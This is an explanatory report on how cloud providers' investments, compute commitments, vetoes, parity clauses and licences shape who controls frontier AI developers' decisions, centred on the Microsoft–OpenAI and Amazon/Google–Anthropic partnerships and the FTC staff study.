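# How cloud compute contracts and minority investments affect control over frontier AI decisions

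## What do a cloud company and an AI developer exchange?

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, come from a handful of companies. Two of the best-known AI developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), rent most of the hardware they use from cloud providers, companies that fill data centres with computers and sell access to them. Their main providers are Microsoft (through Azure), Amazon (through Amazon Web Services, or AWS) and Google (through Google Cloud). These providers have also invested billions of dollars in the developers. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in 2019, and Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic in 2023.

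Money therefore flows in both directions between the cloud provider and the AI developer, which has led competition authorities and people who worry about AI safety to ask who controls the developer's decisions. The developer decides when to train a new model and whether to release it or hold it back as too dangerous. A provider that owns part of the developer and relies on its business has a financial interest in each of those choices. Whether the provider can also influence them depends on terms that vary from deal to deal and that the companies only partly disclose.

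### Why developers rent

Training a frontier model requires a very large block of specialised chips, wired closely together, for weeks or months. The chips process a vast amount of text and other data while software adjusts the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. Serving the finished model, called inference, takes computing capacity for every prompt, so the need grows with the number of customers and lasts as long as the developer offers the model.

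*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is the most detailed public account of the arrangements. The FTC, a competition authority, obtained internal documents from all five companies. Its staff point out that developers need buildings, networks between servers, cooling and power as well as chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The facilities cost far more than any single training run, and no young company could have built them on Amazon's scale from its own funds. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AWS, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an account of the company's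 October earnings call.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design their own chips, and when the FTC staff wrote their report, a developer could use them only by renting them through the designer's cloud. Amazon now plans to offer its Trainium chips outside AWS from the end of 2027. Software written for one kind of chip may not run on another, so a developer that has settled on one provider's chips cannot switch providers as easily as an ordinary cloud customer.

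### The parts of a deal

The provider's money usually buys equity, meaning shares in the developer, or a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares after an agreed event, often the next funding round. Amazon had used both to invest about $8 billion in Anthropic by early 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon valued this investment at $74.2 billion, made up of $42.2 billion in notes and $32 billion in preferred stock, a class of share that typically ranks ahead of common shares if the company is sold or wound up. The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* reports that revaluing the investment added a non-cash gain of roughly $16.8 billion to Amazon's pre-tax income in a single quarter. The same rise in Anthropic's value produced a loss for Anthropic, because the notes it owed were now worth more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the company's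 stock market filing, attributes a reported non-cash loss of about $80 billion to this effect.

In return, the developer makes a compute commitment, which the FTC describes as a promise to spend a set amount of the investment money on the investor's cloud, sometimes within a fixed period. Often the developer owes this amount even if it doesn't use the capacity. A provider may also contribute cloud credits, which the developer can spend only on that provider's services. Discounts are also common, and FTC staff saw some that were much larger than certain advertised discounts.

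Two further elements concern the model itself. A model licence lets the provider use the developer's technology in its own products, as Microsoft has done by building OpenAI's models into its Copilot assistants. Resale lets the provider offer the model to its cloud customers through a marketplace such as Amazon's Bedrock. Customers can choose among models from several developers and pay through their existing cloud accounts. The delivery company DoorDash, for instance, runs a voice assistant on models it accesses through Bedrock. Resale lets the developer reach customers through the provider's existing sales force, and it is a growing business for the provider. Spending on Bedrock by Fortune 500 companies rose almost sevenfold in a year, according to 鲍.

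Internal documents suggest that the investment and the cloud contract were parts of one bargain. FTC staff concluded that several of the companies may have seen the two as linked, and one provider put the large cloud commitment first when listing its strategic reasons for a partnership. At least one provider has publicly denied a link, saying that one team decided on the investment and another negotiated the cloud contract. A document that a company writes for its own executives is better evidence of motive than a statement to the press, though it does not prove that either contract was conditional on the other.

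### A $10 billion deal, step by step

Suppose an AI developer is worth $90 billion and a cloud provider pays it $10 billion for new shares. The developer is then worth $100 billion, and the provider owns a tenth of it. In a second contract, the developer promises to spend $8 billion on the provider's cloud over four years, at $2 billion a year.

The provider installs the machines. Running them costs $1.2 billion a year in power, staff and wear on the hardware. The developer trains its next model on them, sells access to that model and pays the provider $2 billion a year. The provider books this $2 billion as revenue as it delivers the service, and $0.8 billion of it is profit. At the end of the four years the two sides stand as follows, leaving aside what the developer has earned from its customers.

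| | Provider | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | −$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| Cloud bills | +$8 billion | −$8 billion |
| Cost of running the machines | −$4.8 billion | none |
| Net cash | −$6.8 billion | +$2 billion |
| What it has besides cash | A tenth of the developer | A trained model and a customer base |

The provider's $10 billion stake has a net cost of $6.8 billion, because the provider earns $3.2 billion in profit on the cloud contract. That profit is a real saving only if the machines would otherwise have stood idle, since in a shortage the provider could have rented them to someone else at the same margin. But a shortage also protects the provider if the developer defaults. FTC staff quote an internal document in which one provider wrote that it could then resell the capacity or use it internally. The developer has trained a model that it could not otherwise have afforded,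 in exchange for a tenth of its future profits and four years of fixed bills.

FTC staff call this "circular spending", and the phrase has become a standard criticism of the industry. The sales are real, since somebody uses the chips. But a seller that finances its own customer should expect its sales to grow, so investors learn less about independent demand from that growth.

Less of the real revenue is circular in this sense than the stylised deal suggests, at least by now. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, including OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments (Prior 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). The next quarter brought another $10 billion, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). The $34.1 billion total for those fifteen months is about two and a half times what Microsoft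 had reportedly invested in OpenAI by January 2025, so most of the money must have come from OpenAI's customers and its other backers.

Recent contracts also pair investment with a commitment to buy cloud services, but the commitment is now several times larger than the investment. In the early deals the two were about equal, as with the commitment of at least $3 billion in cloud spending against Google's $2.55 billion investment. In November 2025 Microsoft put $5 billion into Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Azure services, according to IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on Microsoft's earnings. The investment firm InterCapital describes an April 2026 deal in which Amazon offered up to $25 billion and Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years. At ratios of four or six to one, the investment covers only a fraction of the promised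 spending. The developer has to find the rest, which makes it more dependent on steady revenue.

The figures in the table above do not show who controls the developer. They would be the same whether the provider had two seats on the developer's board, a veto over its borrowing, or no say in its decisions.

### Chip makers' versions

Chip companies have struck related deals, and in one of them the customer receives equity in its supplier rather than the reverse. In October 2025 the chip designer AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with six gigawatts' worth of processors (the industry measures large computing sites by the electricity they draw). AMD also gave OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it deploys the chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets, which gives it a strong reason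 to keep taking AMD's chips. AMD gets no shares in OpenAI, so it can't influence OpenAI's decisions as a shareholder.

Broadcom, which helps build Google's AI chips, lends to Anthropic instead. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent on equipment. Broadcom provides no cash; Anthropic's quarterly rent becomes debt, and the interest is added to that debt. The rate is 9 per cent, or 13 per cent on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Three memory-chip makers, Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, took the more usual approach and invested in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round.

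### How the sums have grown

The FTC staff's totals, which come from public reports, cover three separate partnerships. By late 2026 the amounts were larger, and companies in one partnership had begun to make deals with companies in another.

| Investor and developer | Invested by January 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $13.75 billion | A stake of about 27 per cent |
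| Amazon in Anthropic | $8 billion | $18 billion by June, with up to $15 billion to come |
| Google in Anthropic | $2.55 billion | A further $30 billion that Google can tie to revenue targets |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Nothing | $5 billion |

Amazon's total comes from its quarterly filing. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* gives the second-quarter purchase, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the $15 billion still outstanding. Only $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic (2026) announced it had raised in May came from large cloud companies, and most of the other named investors were funds that do not provide cloud computing.

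Developers have also spread their business across several cloud companies. All three major clouds sell Claude, and Amazon says OpenAI will use about two gigawatts of its Trainium capacity, starting in 2027. A developer with several suppliers can bargain in a way that OpenAI could not when Microsoft was its only cloud provider, but it also has to pay each supplier.

### Rights to money and rights to decide

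A share normally gives its holder both economic rights and control rights. Economic rights entitle the holder to part of the profits, or of the price if someone buys the company, while control rights let the holder make, approve or block decisions. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in its data on links among some 9,700 organisations, listing investment as one type of relationship and ownership and control as another.

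Even full voting shares give no direct power over a model. Shareholders elect the board of directors and vote on a few large matters such as mergers. The board approves budgets and fundraising, and appoints or dismisses the chief executive. Managers run the company and normally initiate plans to train or release a model. An investor with a tenth of the votes needs other shareholders' support to elect a director, unless a contract reserves it a seat.

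A company can also issue shares that carry only some of the usual rights. Non-voting stock carries only economic rights, except where the law requires a vote. Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, gives even non-voting shareholders a vote on charter changes that would damage the rights of their own class. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company's business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, while other classes carry votes but no claim on profits. Amazon and Google can therefore expect no ordinary votes from their combined economic interest, which is about 28 per cent on the projections in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The holder of a convertible note has even less until the note converts into shares, because it is still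 a lender with a right to repayment.

Other rights come from contracts or the company's charter. A board observer attends meetings and usually reads the board papers but cannot vote. Microsoft had such a seat at OpenAI until July 2024. A veto right lets its holder block listed actions, typically a sale of the company or an issue of shares that would rank above the holder's own. The holder cannot use a veto to initiate actions, but a veto may also affect decisions that are not on the list. For example, if a developer must borrow $20 billion to train its next model, an investor with a veto over large loans can prevent the training run by blocking the loan.

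Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's operating company has been since October 2025. Directors of an ordinary company chiefly serve its shareholders' financial interests, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance those interests against the welfare of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public purpose in its charter. This legally allows directors to give up profit for safety, but does not require them to in any particular case. It also gives nobody outside the company a vote.

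### The decisions at stake

This report looks at five decisions because "control over AI" is too broad to check against a contract. A cloud provider's investment and computing power affect each decision differently.

- Starting a training run. The developer sets aside a large block of chips, perhaps for months. A provider that delivers the block late delays the run, whether or not it holds a single share.
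- Releasing a model. Somebody has to judge that the model is ready, and there must be enough capacity to serve it. If a provider resells the model, its marketplace is one of the places where the release happens.
- Restricting access. A developer may limit a model to chosen customers, exclude certain uses or withdraw it. A provider with a licence may have customers of its own for the same model, and the contract determines whether the restriction applies to them.
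- Changing a safety policy, the written rules on which tests a model must pass and which safeguards it needs. This takes no computing capacity, so an investor can reach it only through the board, a veto or persuasion.
- Pausing. The developer stops training or deployment for a time, and its bills keep arriving. In the invented deal above, six months of idleness would cost $1 billion in capacity that the developer had to pay for and did not use.

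## How can an investor influence decisions on which it has no vote?

A cloud provider can gain influence over an AI developer's decisions without having a vote, much as a bank that has lent money against a machine can often stop the owner from selling it. A contract may let the provider block certain actions, hear about decisions early, or sell a new model from the day the developer does. The provider also owns the data centres, so the developer has to negotiate with it for anything the contract does not cover.

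### What contracts leave open

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what each side must do in every situation that could arise. Long contracts are nearly always incomplete, because nobody can foresee and describe every situation. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, concluded that the owner of an asset makes the decisions about it that the contract does not settle. They call the rights spelled out in the contract specific rights, and the remaining rights, which belong to the owner, residual rights of control.

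In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract doesn't provide for another print run. The owner of the printing press therefore decides whether to print again, and can charge for agreeing.

Suppose a developer has reserved 100,000 chips from a cloud provider for two years and discovers after one year that its next model needs 150,000. The provider cannot take back the first 100,000 without breaking the contract, but it can refuse to supply the other 50,000. Owning the hardware therefore gives the provider more say over the developer's growth than over work for which the developer has already reserved chips.

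By the same reasoning, the developer owns its models, so it decides when to release them if no contract covers the timing. A provider that wants a say in releases has to obtain a specific right to one, or bargain for it using its power over something else.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines an owner's power more narrowly, as the ability to exclude others from using an asset. It also separates control of an asset from a claim on its profits, since a company that wants only the profits can get them by contract. On this view, a cloud provider's shares in a developer add nothing to its power over computing capacity, and it could refuse the extra 50,000 chips just as easily if it owned no shares.

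Hart and Moore point out that the owner of a firm can dismiss individual workers, while a customer or supplier can only stop dealing with the firm as a whole. A cloud provider that disagrees with a developer's head of safety therefore cannot remove that person. It can threaten to end the whole relationship, but it would then be risking all its business with the developer over a disagreement about one model.

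Ownership can also change behaviour before any dispute arises and without anyone making a threat. In Hart and Moore's example, a chef on a luxury yacht could spend 100 on learning a cuisine that only one rich customer will pay for, and the customer would value the meals at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef expects to split the 240 three ways with the skipper and the customer. The chef's share would be 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, he can replace the skipper, so the chef expects half of the 240. That share is 120, which is more than the training costs.

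Writing software for one provider's chips is a similar investment. A developer that expects hard bargaining later may refuse or ask for guaranteed capacity first. Dependence on a provider could therefore affect a developer's choice of hardware years before the two disagree about a release.

### What the FTC asked and what it published

Most of the public evidence about these rights comes from the FTC staff report of January 2025. A year earlier, the FTC had sent compulsory orders to the companies in three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers for a study without pursuing a particular case.

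The FTC's orders required each company to supply documents on its partner's role in decisions to launch, develop or discontinue products, set prices, grant access and hire staff. Each company also had to describe board seats and other oversight rights. Full answers would reveal a good deal about who controls a frontier model, but the public has seen only a fraction of them because the FTC must protect trade secrets. Its staff combined or anonymised much of the material and blacked out names, figures and whole passages.

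| Term | Where staff reported it |
|---|---|
| Compute commitment | All three partnerships, from press reports |
| Share of the developer's revenue | All three in press reports; internal documents confirmed it for more than one |
| Provider's executives may consult with or advise the developer | At least one |
| Advance notice of important decisions | At least one |
| Limits on passing benefits to other cloud companies | More than one |
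| New models must reach the provider's cloud as soon as the developer's own service | At least one |
| Provider's access to core technology | More than one |
| Exchange of employees | At least one |
| Contractual duty to share financial and performance data | At least one |

Readers can't tell which partnership "at least one" refers to, or whether a single provider held several of these rights. This matters for control because a provider with early notice of decisions, weekly revenue figures and a right to simultaneous launches could combine them, whereas a provider with only one might have little influence.

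Companies submitted information until September 2024, and staff added public information up to January 2025. The findings therefore describe the early deals, not the much larger contracts that followed. Staff also said they had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally.

### Vetoes and consultation

An investor can also use a veto to obtain something unrelated to the action it blocks. For example, an investor with a veto over large loans might consent to one only if the developer extends an exclusive cloud contract. A veto gives the investor more influence when the developer needs consent often. A company that raises money twice a year needs it far more often than one that funds itself from revenue.

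Consultation rights let an investor give advice but not block decisions. FTC staff found that in at least one partnership, the provider's executives had an opportunity to advise the developer. One partnership also gave the provider input on a matter that staff had to redact, so the public doesn't know what that right covered.

Advance notice is useful because a provider that learns of a planned release two weeks early can object while the developer can still change its mind, and can bring up its other contractual rights in the discussion. Staff noted that providers had used their consultation rights to differing degrees, and that the rights also differed in how much they could affect a developer's daily operations.

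Personal ties can also give an investor influence without any contractual right. One director sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. Such a director owes duties to both companies and may bring one company's concerns into the other's discussions simply by knowing them.

### Exclusivity, first refusal and simultaneous launch

An exclusivity clause stops the developer from buying computing power elsewhere, or from selling its models through another cloud. If the developer can't turn to a competitor when the provider runs short of chips, the provider's construction schedule limits the developer's training schedule. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for the first years of their partnership.

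A right of first refusal is looser because the developer may seek other offers, but it must give the holder a chance to match the best one. This can discourage competitors from bidding, since preparing a large offer takes work and the holder can then take the deal by matching it.

The contract term that most clearly affects releases is what staff call parity. At least one developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those on its own API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model. It could not release a new model by itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or keep substantially better models for its own customers. According to one provider's notes, its "core ask" was access to models and updates at the same time, and it also sought equal features, prices, pay for sales staff and marketing.

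Parity can delay a release, because the developer must wait if the partner's platform isn't ready. It also rules out a cautious release in which the developer starts with its own service, watches how people use the model, and gives it to resellers a month later. It does not force a release, since a developer that releases the model nowhere has kept its promise. The clause remains confidential, along with any exception for safety testing.

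### Money that arrives in stages

An investor may promise a large sum and pay it in instalments, each due when the developer reaches a milestone such as a revenue target. Google has such terms with Anthropic. The developer still makes its own decisions, but it loses the next instalment if those decisions cause it to miss the milestone.

Suppose an investor has agreed to pay a developer $10 billion if the developer's annual revenue passes a set figure by December. The developer's safety team wants to delay a new model from October until February. Without the model, the company will miss the target. The delay would cost it four months of sales and the $10 billion, or at least the right to demand that money. The investor has influenced the decision without mentioning the model, and perhaps without knowing that it exists.

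Control can also shift as a company's finances change. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, explains a model he and Philippe Aghion published in 1992, in which an entrepreneur with little money needs a wealthy investor. Both want financial returns, but the entrepreneur also gets "private benefits", the economic term for anything she values about the venture besides money. Safe AI development would be a private benefit to a founder who values it.

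An entrepreneur and an investor cannot list every future decision in a contract, so they agree on who will decide in which circumstances. With ordinary debt, the entrepreneur keeps control as long as she pays, and the lender gains it if she defaults. Venture capital contracts can transfer control in stages.

An investor's rights may therefore look harmless until the company has a bad year, and then become decisive. For this reason, the notes that cloud companies hold in developers deserve attention even though they carry no vote. The model also suggests that an entrepreneur may protect herself by building up cash, which she can use to persuade an investor in control to choose the course she prefers.

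Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that Aghion and Bolton's main result holds only under an additional condition. The correction concerns when shifting control between the parties in this way is the best arrangement available to both sides, but lenders acquire rights on default whether or not it is. Bolton regards the idea of private benefits as somewhat vague and the model as too abstract for practical calculations. The model helps identify when control might shift, but can't be used to estimate the risk for a particular developer.

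### What the provider knows

The person with the right to decide often follows someone else's advice. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, information determines who has real authority.

A principal, such as a board of directors, must choose among several projects that look identical until investigated. Some would turn out very badly, so nobody wants to choose blindly. The principal has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and her agent, such as a chief executive, has probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, as long as their interests overlap enough that she prefers his favourite to doing nothing. The agent's choice therefore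 prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

If a busy board investigates successfully in 20 per cent of cases and management does so in 90 per cent, the board makes a real choice in 20 per cent of cases. Management makes the choice in another 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), and in the remaining 8 per cent nobody knows enough to act. The board keeps all of the formal authority throughout. Aghion and Tirole find that agents gain still more real authority when principals are overloaded or decisions are urgent. Directors who get involved only once the documents are final usually have to approve them.

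An outside investor can gain real authority in the same way, but only on matters it understands better than the people with the right to decide. A cloud provider knows when its next data centre will open and how many chips it will hold, so the developer's managers have to plan training around what the provider tells them. But the developer's testers know far more than the provider about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If Aghion and Tirole are right, the provider's knowledge should affect when a training run starts much more than it affects a judgement about safety.

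The FTC study mostly documents information that flowed from developers to providers. At least one provider could see customer numbers for its partner's own API, and one reviewed weekly revenue trends. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other, and a respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One document describes a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for planning AI infrastructure.

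This information helps the provider bargain. A provider that can see the developer running short of money knows when the developer is least able to refuse a request. The provider can also use what it learns to compete, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build their own models. But the information doesn't give the provider real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because the developer already knows its own sales and plans.

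An investor may supervise a company less closely when the company has several investors. Aghion and Tirole note that an owner has less reason to intervene when it must share the benefit with other owners. If Amazon spends months examining a decision at Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also gain from any improvement, even though Amazon did all the work.

### Licences to the model

A licence lets the provider use the technology it has received even if the developer later refuses to cooperate. More than one partnership gave the provider access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, and some allowed it to test or sell what it received. At least one provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

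The effect on safety decisions depends on how the provider accesses the model and what its licence allows. A provider that holds a copy of the model can run it on its own machines, and the developer needs a contractual right to make the provider stop. If the provider can only send requests to a model that the developer hosts, the developer can switch the model off. A licence may cover only released models or also those still in testing, and it may or may not let the developer withdraw a version that proves dangerous.

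Licences also change what the provider would lose if the partnership ended. One provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. As that model improves, the provider needs its partner less and has more bargaining power in the next negotiation.

### The price of switching

Moving to another cloud can be slow and expensive. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later. Developers may also have to rewrite software for different chips and pay egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out. A developer that leaves before meeting its spending commitment may have to pay two providers at once.

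These switching costs give the provider bargaining power. Suppose a developer is worth 100 with its present provider and 60 after switching, because the move would delay its next model and lose it customers. Its shareholders would accept any concession that costs them less than 40 rather than switch, so the provider can extract up to 40. If the two sides split the gain from agreement equally, as Hart and Moore assume in their yacht example, the provider gets 20.

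Now suppose the developer has already adapted its software to a second provider's machines, and that provider has spare capacity. Switching would cost only 5, so the most the current provider can extract falls from 40 to 5, and the even split falls from 20 to 2.5. The developer gains from being able to switch, even if it never does. But a second contract helps only if the second provider has spare capacity, and in late 2023 developers reported waiting months for AI chips on the major clouds.

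### Would the provider carry out its threat?

The example so far leaves out the provider's own losses from a breakdown. The provider would lose a customer and damage its own investment. Suppose it expects 10 in profit from the cloud contract and owns 15 per cent of the developer. If the developer leaves and its value falls by 40, the provider loses 10 in profit and 6 on its shares, or 16 in total. The other shareholders lose 34.

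The provider's shares also reduce what it gains from a concession. If the developer pays the provider *c*, the developer is worth *c* less, and the provider bears 15 per cent of that loss. Compared with a breakdown, agreement leaves the provider better off by 16 + 0.85*c* and the other shareholders better off by 34 − 0.85*c*. The two gains are equal when *c* is about 10.6, roughly half the original 20. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

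| Concession if both sides gain equally | Switching costs 40 | Switching costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider loses nothing in a breakdown | 20 | 2.5 |
| Provider owns 15 per cent and can resell the capacity | 16.5 | 2.1 |
| Provider owns 15 per cent and also loses 10 in profit | 10.6 | −3.8 |

The negative figure means that the provider makes the concession, perhaps as a discount. A provider that owns shares bargains slightly less hard, because it bears part of the harm it causes. The cloud revenue it could lose matters more here, so its position is strongest during a shortage, when other customers would take the machines at once. One provider in the FTC study had in mind reselling the capacity or using it itself after a default, and the same fallback would protect it after a dispute.

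A provider with bargaining power may not use it to make the developer release a model sooner. Grossman and Hart assume that the two sides can renegotiate freely once they know the circumstances. The two sides then choose whatever is worth most to them in total, and bargaining power determines only who pays. Suppose a three-month delay to a model is worth 8 to the developer, because it fears an accident, and costs the provider 3 in lost sales. A powerful provider does better by accepting the delay and charging the developer 5 for it than by insisting on release, so the developer pays more for the delay but still gets it.

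This fails if the developer has no cash to pay with, the problem Aghion and Bolton studied. It also fails if the directors misjudge the danger or the decision can't wait for the talks to finish. The calculation covers only the two companies' gains and losses, so it includes harm to the public only to the extent that one of them cares about that harm or expects to pay for it.

A provider that carries out a threat to switch off machines under contract risks a lawsuit and alarms its other customers. It can more safely refuse extra capacity, offer worse terms at renewal or put the developer at the back of the queue for new chips. Outsiders would struggle to tell such treatment from a real shortage. However, Grossman and Hart treat the relationship as a single event and acknowledge that repetition may change the incentives. A provider that hopes to sell to the developer for ten years has more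 to lose from a threat than in the example.

FTC staff described no case in which a provider tried to change a release by withholding capacity or threatening to, but they redacted so much that this is weak evidence that it never happened. For now, the argument that providers could use capacity this way is based on their incentives, not on a known incident.

### The commissioners' objections

All five FTC commissioners voted to publish the staff report. The chair, Lina Khan, said in the FTC announcement that such partnerships "can create lock-in", but commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from section 5, which discusses possible effects on competition. In that section, staff suggest that the partnerships could limit other developers' access to chips and skilled workers, make it harder for developers to change providers, and give providers sensitive information that their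 competitors lack.

Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves. He called section 5 of the report speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns but thought the report "leaves no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play a significant part in shaping AI products and markets.

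Their objection is strong where staff discuss the wider market, because staff had no evidence from competing developers or smaller cloud companies and acknowledged that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the study's scope. One of the staff's concerns is also weaker now that both OpenAI and Anthropic use several clouds. *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, likewise concludes that the staff's own caveats limit the report's use as a basis for enforcement.

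The objection is weaker against the facts in section 5, such as OpenAI's long move to Azure, because they do not depend on a forecast. It does not apply to section 4, where staff describe the parity term, the advance notice and the access to technology. A reader who followed Ferguson's advice would therefore still have most of the evidence about control.

Holyoak also suggested examining a question the study had left out, namely whether contracts between cloud companies and developers contain terms or design requirements that restrict what consumer products may output. She argued that some cloud companies had shown a willingness to censor certain viewpoints, and that some of the firms had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop AI. She gave no example from the five companies' contracts, so her suggestion is as speculative as the staff's list of areas to watch.

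A contract that required a model to refuse or answer certain requests, or that imposed or forbade a safety filter, would let a cloud company shape the model's behaviour without owning shares or holding a board seat. The agency's staff published no such term, but much of the contracts remains confidential, so nobody outside the companies and the agency can be sure that none exists.

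## How has Microsoft's say over OpenAI changed since 2019?

The contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI are confidential, but a UK merger inquiry and a lawsuit have made their partnership the best documented between a cloud provider and an AI developer. The two companies have rewritten their agreement five times since 2019. Microsoft began as OpenAI's dominant investor and soon became its only cloud provider. By late 2026, Microsoft still had a large stake, but OpenAI could buy computing power from any company and sell its models through any cloud.

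The table leaves out a 2021 agreement under which Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the subject of an unusual clause explained below.

| Agreement | Microsoft's stake | Cloud rights | Licence | Revenue share | Board position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion; capped returns | Exclusive provider | Commercial licence | Not public | Could appoint a director, but never did |
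| January 2023 | $13 billion in total; capped returns | Exclusive provider | Exclusive, except for AGI | Each company pays the other | No director; an observer from December 2023 to July 2024 |
| January 2025 | Percentage not public | First refusal on new capacity; API still exclusive | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |
| October 2025 | About 27 per cent; no cap | API still exclusive; first refusal ends | Exclusive until AGI; models and products through 2032 | Lasts until experts verify AGI | None |
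| April 2026 | "Major shareholder", no new figure | Products ship first on Azure; any cloud may sell them | Non-exclusive, through 2032 | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030, up to a cap | None |

The earlier terms come mainly from the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision with many figures and clauses blacked out. The later terms come from OpenAI's announcements (OpenAI, 2025; OpenAI, 2026).

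In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping them. In January 2026 the judge threw out two claims against Microsoft but sent the claim of aiding and abetting to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The jury therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had aided and abetted OpenAI's leaders, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk said he would appeal.

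The case therefore produced no finding on how much control Microsoft had, but it produced sworn testimony and hundreds of private messages. Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his claims, so those exhibits may overstate Microsoft's influence.

### A veto, and a board seat Microsoft never took

In its early years OpenAI changed cloud providers without much trouble. It ran its research on AWS, moved to Azure in 2016 for $50 million of donated computing, and turned to Google in 2017 for a project that Microsoft's cloud executives considered too expensive. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reconstructed this history from more than 200 court documents.

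In March 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The nonprofit controlled the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, with an option to invest another $1 billion, and received exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence.

Microsoft also got a veto over some of OpenAI's corporate decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 describes approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, mergers and dissolution. Each needed the consent of partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it could have blocked any of them by itself. None of the decisions that GeekWire lists concerns training or releasing a model.

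The 2019 and 2021 agreements also let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never appointed one, and the 2023 agreement dropped the right. A Microsoft director would have had only one vote, but on the board that could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the company to make more from Azure than from its shares in OpenAI. In a July 2019 email she also doubted that the cap on returns would restrict anyone, because it was worth more than 90 per cent of public companies. By January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, GeekWire reported from the trial.

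The 2023 agreement was to run for about eight years and required OpenAI to do all its computing on Azure, from research to customer services. OpenAI still decided which models to develop and what research to pursue, according to the Competition and Markets Authority.

### Pressure to earn money

The prospect of another investment gave Microsoft influence over OpenAI's priorities that did not depend on a contractual right. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that the goal people at the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI to reach that goal before they invested again, perhaps as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team and built up its business with corporate customers.

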